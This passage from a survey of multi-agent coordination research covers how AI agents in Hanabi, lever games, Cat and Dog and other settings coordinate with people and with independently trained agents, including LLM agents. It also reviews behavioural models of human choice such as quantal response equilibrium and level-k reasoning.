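Participants' opinions were much clearer. At the end, they favoured SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which program they preferred, trusted and understood better. They were split on the eighth, mental effort, and some found Other-Play undemanding because they had given up on it. After Other-Play ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

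People who considered themselves experienced at Hanabi rated Other-Play lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Even the three participants who reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Siu and colleagues suggest that Other-Play fails to meet human expectations because its training assumes a partner trained in the same way. Human players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss afterwards what went wrong. Other-Play also doesn't remove every private signal. Some of its agents use a colour hint to signal something about discarding the fifth card, which a person could discover only by watching for a long time. Experienced players have more expectations for such a partner to violate. This explanation fits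 the ratings, but the experiment didn't test it by changing the programs' conventions. Most participants were experienced, so the overall preference for SmartBot might be weaker among beginners.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) followed up with 241 people and a wider set of programs. It found that several measures taken from games between programs, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it worked with other programs, predicted people's preferences better than a team's final score did. So tests between programs can still help predict whether people will like an agent, even when they predict the score poorly.

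### What people read into a hint

Siu and colleagues asked people what they thought of their partners. Fukushima and colleagues looked instead for signs of shared conventions in the moves themselves. For every card a player puts down in Hanabi, they calculated the probability that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate:

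$$\text{gap}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i,$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the literal failure probability of the $i$-th card played and $y_i$ is 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose hints have told Ann that a card is red or blue and ranks from 2 to 5. Eight cards she hasn't seen fit this description. The red stack needs a 2 and the blue stack needs a 4. Three of the eight cards are a red 2 or a blue 4, so the literal failure probability is 5/8. If Ann plays many cards like this and only a few fail, she is probably inferring something from her partner's choice of hints.

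Fukushima and colleagues proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold: the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown. If the first and third conditions hold, a gap that stays away from zero means the partner's choices conveyed more than their literal content. Fukushima and colleagues stress that the size of the gap does not measure how much the choices conveyed. An agent that plays only cards certain to fit, for example, has a gap of exactly zero, however informative its partner's hints are.

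| Who played the cards | Cards played | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People paired with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People paired with programs | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Programs paired with programs | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

In human pairs, the card with the lowest literal failure probability would have failed 15.6% of the time. The players often chose cards that looked riskier, yet only 5.3% of them failed. This is hard to explain unless the players inferred more from hints than their literal meaning.

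The figure for pairs of programs doesn't show that programs in general lack conventions. It comes from seven simple rule-based agents, and 82% of the cards they played were certain to fit. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which controls what they infer from past moves, had gaps of up to 21.7 points when playing with copies of themselves.

Comparisons between the rows are also uncertain because they involve different groups of players. The human pairs played on a website whose community publishes its own conventions, so they probably relied on conventions more than casual players do. In the games between people and programs, two of the 228 participants supplied 53% of the human plays. Giving every participant equal weight narrows that gap to 14.6 points.

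A comparison within the human–program games avoids most of these problems. The original experimenters randomly assigned one of three programs to each game. Two, Full and Intentional, chose hints to prompt particular actions from the person. The third, Outer, gave information without such a purpose. People took similar literal risks with all three, between 38% and 41%, but their cards failed 14.4% of the time with Full, 17.6% with Intentional and 34.4% with Outer. Fukushima and colleagues also found the difference between Outer and the other two when they compared each person's games with different partners.

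People apparently expected a hint to serve a purpose, and their plays failed more often when it didn't. This was clearest for cards that no hint had pointed to. In human pairs, these cards failed 22.3% of the time, far below the 68.5% predicted from a literal reading of the hints. With programs as partners, they failed 84.3% of the time, above the predicted 72.2%. This would happen if players relied on a convention their partner didn't share, though the numbers alone can't prove that this was the reason.

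A larger gap can come with a lower score. Human–program teams had a larger gap than pairs of programs, but under the published rules they averaged 7.2 points and the pairs of programs averaged 10.7. Many of the human–program teams lost all three lives, and the published rules don't count the cards a team played before doing so. Counting those cards raises the average to 12.1 for human–program teams and 11.7 for pairs of programs.

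### Is it only a matter of choosing the right equilibrium?

A defender of equilibrium could blame all these failures on the choice of equilibrium. An English agent that knew which plan German players follow could play its half of that plan and be an ideal partner. The Hanabi results suggest something similar, since people did better with programs that chose hints in a way they could interpret. In Diplomacy, the agent whose training started from human data used much the same training method as DORA but scored 36.3% among SearchBots, compared with DORA's 11.0%. Better network design doesn't explain this success, because a SearchBot rebuilt with the newer kind of network scored only 13.9% among the old ones.

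However, the same score is evidence that SearchBots are not in equilibrium with each other. Seven SearchBots average 14.3% each. If they were in equilibrium, no agent could average more than this by replacing one of them, yet the human-started agent averaged 36.3%. The same reasoning applies to DipNets, since a SearchBot averaged 49.4% among six of them. No outsider in the experiment averaged more than 14.3% among six DORAs, although none had trained specifically to exploit them. If SearchBot and DipNet are reasonable stand-ins for people, an agent that plays well with people has to respond to play that is not an equilibrium.

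The human-started agent's score among SearchBots fell with longer training, from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. A version that also updated the network proposing its orders scored only 18.6% after 300,000. These results also suggest that human-like play is not an equilibrium, because an agent that started at an equilibrium would have no incentive to leave it. Errors in the networks may account for some of the drift, so this isn't proof. But the results do show that starting from human play is not enough to keep self-play compatible with it.

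The objection is harder to defend in the ultimatum game, because no equilibrium of the money payoffs fits the rejections. A defender can reply that Bob cares about more than money. Suppose every dollar by which Ann gets more than him reduces his satisfaction by the equivalent of 50 cents. An offer of $2 leaves him $6 behind, so accepting is worth $2-3=-1$ and he rejects it. Accepting $3 is worth $3-2=1$, so he takes it. If Ann doesn't know how much the gap bothers him, she may sometimes offer too little, so rejections can occur in equilibrium.

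This lets equilibrium describe people, but only by changing the payoffs, and an agent can't learn the new payoffs from the rules. They also vary from place to place. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that Asian responders rejected more often than American ones, after allowing for the size of the offer. Asking responders to name their lowest acceptable offer in advance raised rejections by about 13 percentage points. A designer would have to estimate such preferences from human behaviour before computing any equilibrium.

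Even when conventions are the only difficulty, people may not share a single equilibrium for an agent to choose. If 70% of German players support an English attack on Belgium and 30% expect English support for their own attack, an English agent should attack Belgium, because that is the best response to the players it will meet. The agent and its partners are still not in equilibrium, since the 30% could gain by supporting the English attack instead.

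## Coordinating with strangers without human data

An English agent can find its best response only if its designers know how often German players follow each plan. Without records of human play, they have to choose between equilibria in some other way. One approach is to look for a strategy that a stranger could also work out from the rules of the game.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, turned this idea into a training target called *zero-shot coordination*. They imagine several designers, such as rival makers of self-driving cars, whose agents will have to cooperate in situations nobody can list in advance. The designers may agree on a general learning rule. Each then trains an agent alone, and the agents meet without having practised together. Suppose two independent runs of the rule $L$ on a game $G$ produce strategies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The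 aim is to maximise the average cross-play score,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\pi'\sim L(G)}\bigl[J(\pi,\pi')\bigr],$$

whereas self-play maximises $J(\pi,\pi)$.

The partner in this definition is another trained agent, not a person. Hu and colleagues consider good cross-play necessary for playing well with people, but only experiments can show whether a rule that avoids arbitrary choices also suits human partners.

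### Other-Play and the lever game

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1.0 if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. The levers have no labels that both players can see.

A self-play agent settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1.0 with itself. Two agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever, but self-play agents never choose it.

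*Other-Play* changes the training objective so that the agent finds this lever. A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling of its states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. Let $\Phi$ be the set of all symmetries, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be the strategy $\pi$ after relabelling. Other-Play maximises

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\bigl[J(\pi,\phi(\pi))\bigr],$$

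the average score with a partner who follows the same strategy under a random relabelling.

Any shuffle of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but the 0.9 lever has to stay where it is, because no other lever pays the same. Suppose the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$. Relabelling spreads the rest of the partner's probability evenly over the other nine levers, so

$$J_{\text{OP}}=0.9\,q^2+\frac{(1-q)^2}{9}.$$

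This is 1/9 at $q=0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $q=1$. The agent therefore always pulls the 0.9 lever, and so does any other agent trained the same way.

The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable. During training, Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player in every game, so one player's red may be the other's blue. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method, using four network designs. Other-Play raised the average cross-play score of SAD, the self-play method, from 2.5 to 15.3. It also raised the score of the version of SAD with an extra training task from 17.7 to 22.1, but excluding the worst agent of each type removes most of that gain.

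Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. Both agents played the same 20 decks, but no person played the same deck twice. Other-Play scored higher on 15 decks, tied on two and lost on three. Teams with the Other-Play agent still lost all three lives in 45% of their games, compared with 85% for teams with the self-play agent. Other-Play's average score of 15.8 with people includes cards played before a team lost its last life. Under the published rules, those games would have scored zero.

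One limitation is that the designers have to supply the symmetries. This is easy for Hanabi's colours, but finding all the symmetries of an arbitrary game is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same shape, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

Relabelling also removes only conventions that treat symmetric options differently, which is why some Other-Play agents still use private signals. For example, if a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card", the convention treats all colours alike, so shuffling them doesn't discourage it.

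### When symmetry leaves a tie

Other-Play can also have several best strategies that don't work together. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-round lever game. In each round, both players choose one of two levers, earning 1 if they match and losing 1 if they don't. After the first round, each sees which lever the other chose.

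With no shared labels, the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they have to choose at random again. Both plans earn 0.5 on average, and Other-Play rates them equally. But if one player repeats and the other switches after a match, they always fail to match in the second round, and their average falls to −0.5. Separate training runs produced both plans.

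Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by training several strategies, giving each a number and keeping the one with the highest number. The numbers came from a neural network with fixed random weights, which all the designers shared. With 32 strategies, cross-play scores came close to the theoretical maximum. Treutlein and colleagues also proved that Other-Play with such a tie-breaking rule is optimal for designers who share an algorithm but no labels.

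Treutlein and colleagues regard this proof as evidence against the target itself. A shared random network is an arbitrary convention that the designers agreed on beforehand, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to avoid. The problem is worse in a second game, where one player has an extra task in a later round, which makes the two players distinguishable. Other-Play uses this difference to decide who switches levers after a mismatch, although the task is irrelevant to that choice. They would prefer both players to randomise, but no tie-breaking rule can select that strategy because it earns less in training.

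They propose letting designers agree only on high-level ideas, not on code, parameters or random seeds. This is closer to the situation of two strangers, but they concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. Without a precise line, nobody can prove that a method is optimal.

### Off-Belief Learning

A convention works because one player infers something from another's choice. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, control that inference directly, without using the game's symmetries. Their agent learns a strategy $\pi_1$ that is best on two assumptions: that a fixed strategy $\pi_0$ chose every past action, and that $\pi_1$ will choose every future one. The value of being at an information set $I$ is therefore

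$$V(I)=\sum_{h\in I}\Pr(h\mid I,\pi_0)\;V^{\pi_1}(h),$$

where $V^{\pi_1}(h)$ is the expected score if everyone plays $\pi_1$ from history $h$ onwards.

If $\pi_0$ acts at random, the agent takes a hint that a card is green to mean only that the card is green, and ignores the partner's reasons for giving the hint. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts. *Off-Belief Learning* calls the resulting policy an optimal *grounded* policy.

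Cat and Dog, a game from the same work, shows the effect. Ann sees either a cat or a dog, with equal probability, on her side of a wall. She can end the game and gain 1 point, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or turn a light on Bob's side on or leave it off without losing points. If the game continues, Bob either names the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gains half a point. They share all the points.

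The players score 10 every time if both understand "on" to mean cat or both understand it to mean dog. If they use different codes, they score −10, so pairs of self-play agents from separate runs average 0.

With Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as if Ann had set it at random. Either guess would then score 0 on average, so he declines to guess and gets 0.5 points. If the wall is gone, he can see the animal and names it correctly. Ann expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game and −5 + 10 = 5 from removing the wall. She removes the wall, and independently trained agents all do the same.

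The result is unique because $\pi_0$ fixes the players' beliefs in advance. Given those beliefs, the last player to move has a definite best action, the player before can anticipate it, and so on back to the start. A little randomness in the choice of actions breaks ties. In ordinary self-play, beliefs and strategies depend on each other, so there can be several equilibria. The drawback of Off-Belief Learning is that $\pi_1$ need not be an equilibrium.

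Designers can repeat the process by using $\pi_1$ as the new $\pi_0$. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner's earlier hints came from a sensible level-1 player, so it can start to infer why they were given. In Cat and Dog this changes nothing, because a level-1 Ann is equally unlikely to use the light for either animal. In Hanabi, a level-1 agent scores 20.9 when playing with itself, without relying on any convention, and higher levels do better. Fukushima and colleagues found that the convention gap also rises with each level, from only 1.6 percentage points at level 1. If repeating the process stops changing the strategy, the result is approximately a subgame perfect equilibrium.

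The uniqueness proof covers games in which players take turns, but a unique strategy isn't always a good one. Suppose Bob pulls his lever after Ann in the lever game, without seeing her choice. He assumes she chose at random, so each 1.0 lever is worth 0.1 to him and the 0.9 lever only 0.09. He therefore picks evenly among the nine better levers, and Ann's best reply is to do the same. They average 0.11, although Other-Play solves this game easily.

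### Reasoning one level at a time

Behavioural economists had used a similar hierarchy to describe how people think in games. In *k-level reasoning*, a level-0 player acts at random and a level-$k$ player best-responds to level $k-1$. Unlike Off-Belief Learning, k-level reasoning makes the same assumption about the partner's past and future actions.

In Cat and Dog, a level-1 Ann expects Bob to act at random even if he can see the animal. She has no reason to spend points on removing the wall, so she ends the game for 1 point. A level-2 Ann expects a level-1 Bob, who names any animal he can see, so she removes the wall. But a level-2 Bob expects Ann to end the game at once, so his training gives him no reason to learn what to do if she doesn't.

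Hu and colleagues (2020) tried k-level reasoning in Hanabi and never got a cross-play score above 2.5. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) found in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that the training procedure caused much of the problem. The usual procedure trains each level to play with the frozen level below it, so the new agent picks up that partner's quirks. A level-5 agent trained this way lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with its own level-4 partner, but in 19.8% of games with level-4 agents from other training runs.

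Cui and colleagues instead trained all the levels at the same time, so each level practised with a partner that was still changing. This reduced the 19.8% to 0.6%. They then added an agent trained to play well with the whole hierarchy. The table gives average scores out of 25. The last column shows scores with a clone, a model trained to copy human moves from 208,974 online games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With the clone |
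|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 16.0 |
| K-level, one level at a time | 17.0 | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| K-level, all levels together | 22.3 | 22.1 | 15.9 |
| The same, with the added agent | 23.4 | 23.3 | 16.6 |

Cross-play scores are again a poor predictor of how well agents play with human-like partners. Other-Play scores over four points higher than the slower form of k-level reasoning in cross-play, but over four points lower when paired with the clone. Other-Play agents almost always hint at ranks, which keep their labels when training shuffles the colours. They share this convention with one another, but they scored only 4.1 with a partner trained to hint at colours. Methods that start from random play and build up slowly seem to rely less on any one convention.

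### Training with many different partners

An agent can also prepare for strangers by training with many different partners. In *Fictitious Co-Play*, designers train a set of self-play agents from different random seeds and save copies of each at several stages of training. They then train a new agent to do well with all of them. The finished agents follow different conventions and the early copies are less skilled, so the new agent has to cope with both kinds of variation.

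Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, using the cooking game Overcooked. Their agent scored higher with human partners than agents trained through self-play or with a model that imitated human players. Participants also preferred it.

Later work varied the training in other ways. The training partners in Fictitious Co-Play all try to maximise the game's score, which people may not do. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, gave the partners hidden preferences and reported higher scores with people. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, trained agents with a single partner across a huge number of generated kitchens and other tasks. Habits that depend on one layout are useless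 in the next, so the agents had to learn more general ways of cooperating. The researchers too reported that their agents did better with people than competing methods did.

These experiments used games where players can watch each other work, so an agent can notice what its partner is doing and adapt. In the lever game, a population of self-play agents does not help. Treutlein and colleagues point out that these agents all pull 1.0 levers, so the best response is to pull one too. The 0.9 lever earns nothing with such partners, though it is the best choice for two strangers who both reason about the problem.

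### A test with human-like partners in Hanabi

Researchers had used private data and models to measure play with human-like partners, so their results were hard to compare. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built four standard partners for Hanabi, two each for two-player and three-player games. They first trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. The clones were unreliable in unfamiliar positions. In three-player games with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives at least 66% of the time.

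Dizdarević and colleagues therefore improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the cloned behaviour. The finished proxies lost all their lives in fewer than 0.4% of games. The two-player proxies still picked the same move as the human 63% of the time, three to eight percentage points below the clones, and gave hints about as often as people do.

Entrants register an experiment in advance and then play 1,000 games with the proxies through a server. They cannot download the proxies, but they may train on a small public set of 3,079 human games. The table gives average scores, counting any game in which the team lost all its lives as zero.

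| Agent | Human Hanabi data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone | Full set | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.0 | – |
| Best response to a clone | Public set | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Clone improved by self-play | Public set | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
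| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of the conventions | None | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Clone | Public set | 2.1 | 3.3 |

Off-Belief Learning came within two points of the 22.8 that the two-player proxies score with each other, and it beat every method that used the public games. A best response to a clone trained on the full set of human games scored higher. Off-Belief Learning therefore looks like a good substitute for human data when data are scarce, at least in two-player Hanabi.

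Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than in Overcooked, even though it trained with 144 partners (four stages of each of 36 agents). This result comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence about the method in general. Other-Play had a median of 19 and an average of 13.9, because it usually played well but sometimes failed completely.

DeepSeek-R1, a language model released in 2025, had no training specific to Hanabi. In two-player games its median score was zero, with or without the description of the conventions. It had the highest three-player average of the agents without access to the full data, but it played only 100 games, and its lead over the improved clone is too small to be strong evidence that it plays better.

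The proxies imitate hanab.live players, so an agent that scores well with them may not score well with casual players. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies with people.

### Language models as strangers

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people coordinate, and companies already deploy agents built on different models side by side. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested such agents on nine small games, including Cat and Dog. Some agents received a description of the game and chose each move in turn. Others wrote a program that could play both roles. The models received an explanation of cross-play and instructions to maximise it.

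The programs usually scored well with themselves and much worse with programs written by other models, or by the same model on another attempt. Many defaulted to alphabetical order but applied it differently. In Cat and Dog, some paired "cat" with "on", while others read off and on as 0 and 1 and paired "cat" with "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

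Agents that chose each move in turn had similar trouble. When Gemini 3 Pro played Ann, it noted that any code for the light would be arbitrary, then chose "on" for cat and called this the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated dog as the natural meaning of "on". GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each failed often in seven of the nine games, even when paired with a copy of itself.

Stronger models were not reliably better. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe solution to Cat and Dog, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. More reasoning made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini worse because they more often concluded that a shared code existed, but it made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

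When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned the light on for both animals. The information should have helped, since two copies with the same idea of a natural code could score 10.

Labels can also help strangers coordinate. In one game with two equally good codes and a safe alternative, programs written by different models nearly always agreed on a code by matching letters to numbers in order. Other-Play ignores labels, so it would have chosen the safe option. In another game, one player shows a card to point a partner to a target card in the partner's hand. Suppose the target matches none of the first player's cards, but the partner's other card matches one of them exactly. People then show a card that doesn't match, because they would have shown the matching one to indicate the other card. Agents that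 chose each move in turn did this too and scored about as well as people.

But shared meanings and payoffs can favor different choices. In a version of the lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the rest and another had a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

Hayler and colleagues then gave every agent the same short definition of a coordination-friendly action. Under this definition, agents should avoid any signal they could swap for an equivalent one and any division of roles they could reverse. This resembles zero-shot coordination, except that the designers agree on a paragraph of English instead of a learning rule. The definition made failures rarer in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but it helped the written programs much less. An automated search later found a definition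 about a third as long that worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. The shorter definition recommends actions that are reasonable "under several plausible partner interpretations".

The table compares Cat and Dog with a similar ten-round game, in which players can try a signal, see whether the guess was right and keep a code that works. The same model played both roles in each game.

| Game and model | Score without the definition | Score with it | Failures without it | Failures with it |
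|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog, Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 | 5.0 | 53% | 0% |
| Cat and Dog, GPT-5.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 9% | 0% |
| Ten rounds, Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.8 | 50.0 | 4% | 0% |
| Ten rounds, GPT-5.2 | 82.7 | 50.0 | 16% | 0% |

In the longer game, the definition removed the failures, but the models also scored much lower. They took the safe 5 points in every round and never built a code, although they had time to. Hayler and colleagues note that Off-Belief Learning would probably do the same, because it treats every earlier signal as if a random player had sent it and so discards whatever the partners have already worked out.

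## Predicting human choices and responding to them

Off-Belief Learning and Fictitious Co-Play do not use records of what people have done before, which are the most direct evidence about human partners. Behavioural economists fit simple models of choice to such records, and computer scientists use them to train networks that imitate people. Either kind of model can provide an estimate of how often German players in Diplomacy follow each plan, an estimate that the English agent lacked.

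### Mistakes that depend on their cost

In a quantal response equilibrium, people make mistakes, but they make costly ones less often than cheap ones. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the concept. Its usual *logit* form turns expected payoffs into probabilities:

$$\sigma_i(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u_i(a,\sigma_{-i})}}{\sum_b e^{\lambda u_i(b,\sigma_{-i})}}.$$

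At $\lambda=0$ players choose at random, and as $\lambda$ grows they come closer to best-responding. The payoffs on the right depend on the other players' probabilities, which come from the same formula. In equilibrium the formula holds for every player at once, so all players correctly allow for each other's errors. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that such an equilibrium always exists and that it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish.

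Jack Ochs (1995) ran an experiment using matching pennies with one payoff raised from 1 to 4. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Nash equilibrium predicts that raising the row player's payoff changes only the column player's behaviour. She still mixes evenly, because her probabilities have to keep him indifferent and his payoffs are the same as before. He has to keep her indifferent too, so he plays left with probability $q$ such that $4q=1-q$, or 20% of the time.

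Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, repeated McKelvey and Palfrey's analysis of Ochs's data, fitting a new $\lambda$ to each block of rounds.

| Rounds | Up, observed | Up, fitted | Left, observed | Left, fitted | Fitted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 1.8 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 39.3% | 40.5% | 1.6 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 61.4% | 30.2% | 30.1% | 3.3 |
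| 49–52 | 45.5% | 50.0% | 28.5% | 20.0% | Over 1,000,000 |

The first block shows how each player's errors depend on the other's. Turocy converted the payoffs to cents. If the column player chooses left 38.3% of the time, up is worth 0.43 cents to the row player and down 0.17. Multiplying the difference by $\lambda$ and exponentiating gives odds of 1.6 to 1 for up, or 61.6%. If the row player chooses up that often, right is worth 0.69 cents to the column player and left 0.43. The same calculation gives odds of 1.6 to 1 for right, so the column player chooses left 38.3% of the time, as assumed.

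Unlike Nash equilibrium, the fitted model captures that row players mostly favoured up and that column players chose left much more than 20% of the time. But it overstated the effect of the raised payoff in the first two blocks. In the last four rounds, row players chose up less than half the time, which no value of $\lambda$ can produce, so the best fit was the Nash equilibrium itself. Turocy also fitted $\lambda$ separately to each block, so the table shows how well the model can fit choices already observed, which is easier than predicting new ones.

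### What the free parameters allow

Researchers can also make the model fit by changing the assumed distribution of errors. If any distribution is allowed, the concept is hard to refute, as the encyclopedia article *Quantal response equilibrium* explains. *S Equilibrium* (2023) lists the usual restrictions: players give every action some probability, adjust smoothly as payoffs change, choose an action more often when its expected payoff rises, and choose better actions more often than worse ones.

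With these restrictions, a single experiment can refute the model. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) gave each player a safe option worth 160 or 200 cents and a risky one worth 10 or 370 cents.

| | Left (safe) | Right (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Up (safe) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| Down (risky) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In a quantal response equilibrium, the column player never chooses the risky option less than half the time, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If he did, the row player's risky option would pay more on average than her safe one, so she would choose it more than half the time. His own risky option would then be the better one, and he would choose it more than half the time, a contradiction. In the experiment, column players chose it 35% of the time, and less than half the time in all six sessions.

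Goeree and colleagues explain this by risk aversion. Like the responders in the ultimatum game, the players cared about something other than their expected winnings. Replacing a payoff of $x$ with $x^{1-r}$ makes large prizes count for less, but adds a second free parameter. To test this explanation, the experimenters had the same people choose between safe and risky lotteries, with no opponent. They used these choices to estimate $r=0.31$ and a level of error. Neither number was estimated from play in the game, yet the equilibrium calculated from them predicted that play closely.

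Across three sets of experiments, Goeree and colleagues' estimates of $r$ were nearly the same (0.42, 0.44 and 0.43), while their estimates of the error parameter (the inverse of $\lambda$) varied from 0.010 to 0.150. Some of that variation comes from the units in which the experimenters measured payoffs, but a designer who wants to predict play in a new game still can't just copy $\lambda$ from an old one.

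### Steps of reasoning

Quantal response equilibrium assumes that people know how often others err, which they might learn over many rounds. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), 50 people played matching pennies only once. The row player earned 80 cents for a match and 40 cents otherwise, and the column player earned the reverse. Choices were close to fifty-fifty, as Nash equilibrium predicts. When the row player's payoff for one of the two matches, top and left, rose to $3.20, 96% of row players chose top and 84% of column players chose right.

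Given those frequencies, row players earned only about 11 cents more from top than from bottom, while column players earned about 37 cents more from right than from left. If everyone had the same $\lambda$, column players should have made fewer mistakes than row players, but they made four times as many (16% against 4%). *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) reports a similar failure when the same $\lambda$ is used for both this game and another in which the raised payoff was cut to 44 cents. The model then fails to predict most of the drop in row players choosing top, from 96% in this game to 8% in the other.

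The *level-k* model, the same k-level reasoning already used for Hanabi agents, does not assume that players' expectations are correct. A level-1 row player expects a random opponent, so she expects $1.80 from top and 60 cents from bottom. A level-2 column player expects her to choose top, so he chooses right. With the payoff cut to 44 cents, the same reasoning leads to bottom and left, which 92% of row players and 80% of column players chose. The model's success depends partly on how many levels of reasoning it assumes, since a level-3 row player would make the opposite choice in both games.

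The best-known test is a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should guess above 67, since the average can't exceed 100. If everyone sees this, nobody should guess above 44, and so on down to the only Nash equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 0. In a large group, a level-1 player expects an average of 50 and guesses 33, and a level-2 player guesses 22.

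In a *cognitive hierarchy*, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, a level-$k$ player best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. The share of players at each level follows a Poisson distribution, $f(k)=e^{-\tau}\tau^k/k!$, where $\tau$ is the average number of steps. With $\tau=1.5$, a level-2 player thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1, so she expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7.

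| Level | Share of players at τ = 1.5 | Guess, level-k | Guess, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 and above | 7% | Below 10 | Below 23 |

The cognitive hierarchy therefore predicts an average guess of about 33. When Rosemarie Nagel (1995) ran the game, first guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22. The winning number was around 25, so a player who guessed 0 would have lost to someone who roughly anticipated the other guesses. Guesses fell towards 0 as groups repeated the game, so a value of $\tau$ estimated from beginners would soon be out of date.

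### Predicting games the models have not seen

All these models have parameters that researchers fit to data, so a fair comparison tests them on choices not used for fitting. James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown (2010) did this with data from several earlier experiments on games played once. The best predictor was *quantal level-k*, in which players reason a limited number of steps and are less likely to make a mistake the more it would reduce their payoff. It has more parameters than either of the two models it combines, but parameters that only fit noise don't improve predictions on new data.

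In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson, Enke and Griffiths (2025) collected over 90,000 human choices in more than 2,400 computer-generated two-player games. A neural network trained on this data predicted choices more accurately than the leading theories. By modifying the network, they found that how well people best-respond and reason about others depends on the game's complexity. This is a problem for any model that uses the same $\lambda$ or $\tau$ for every game. However, the games were small payoff tables, with no partner to get to know and no history to interpret.

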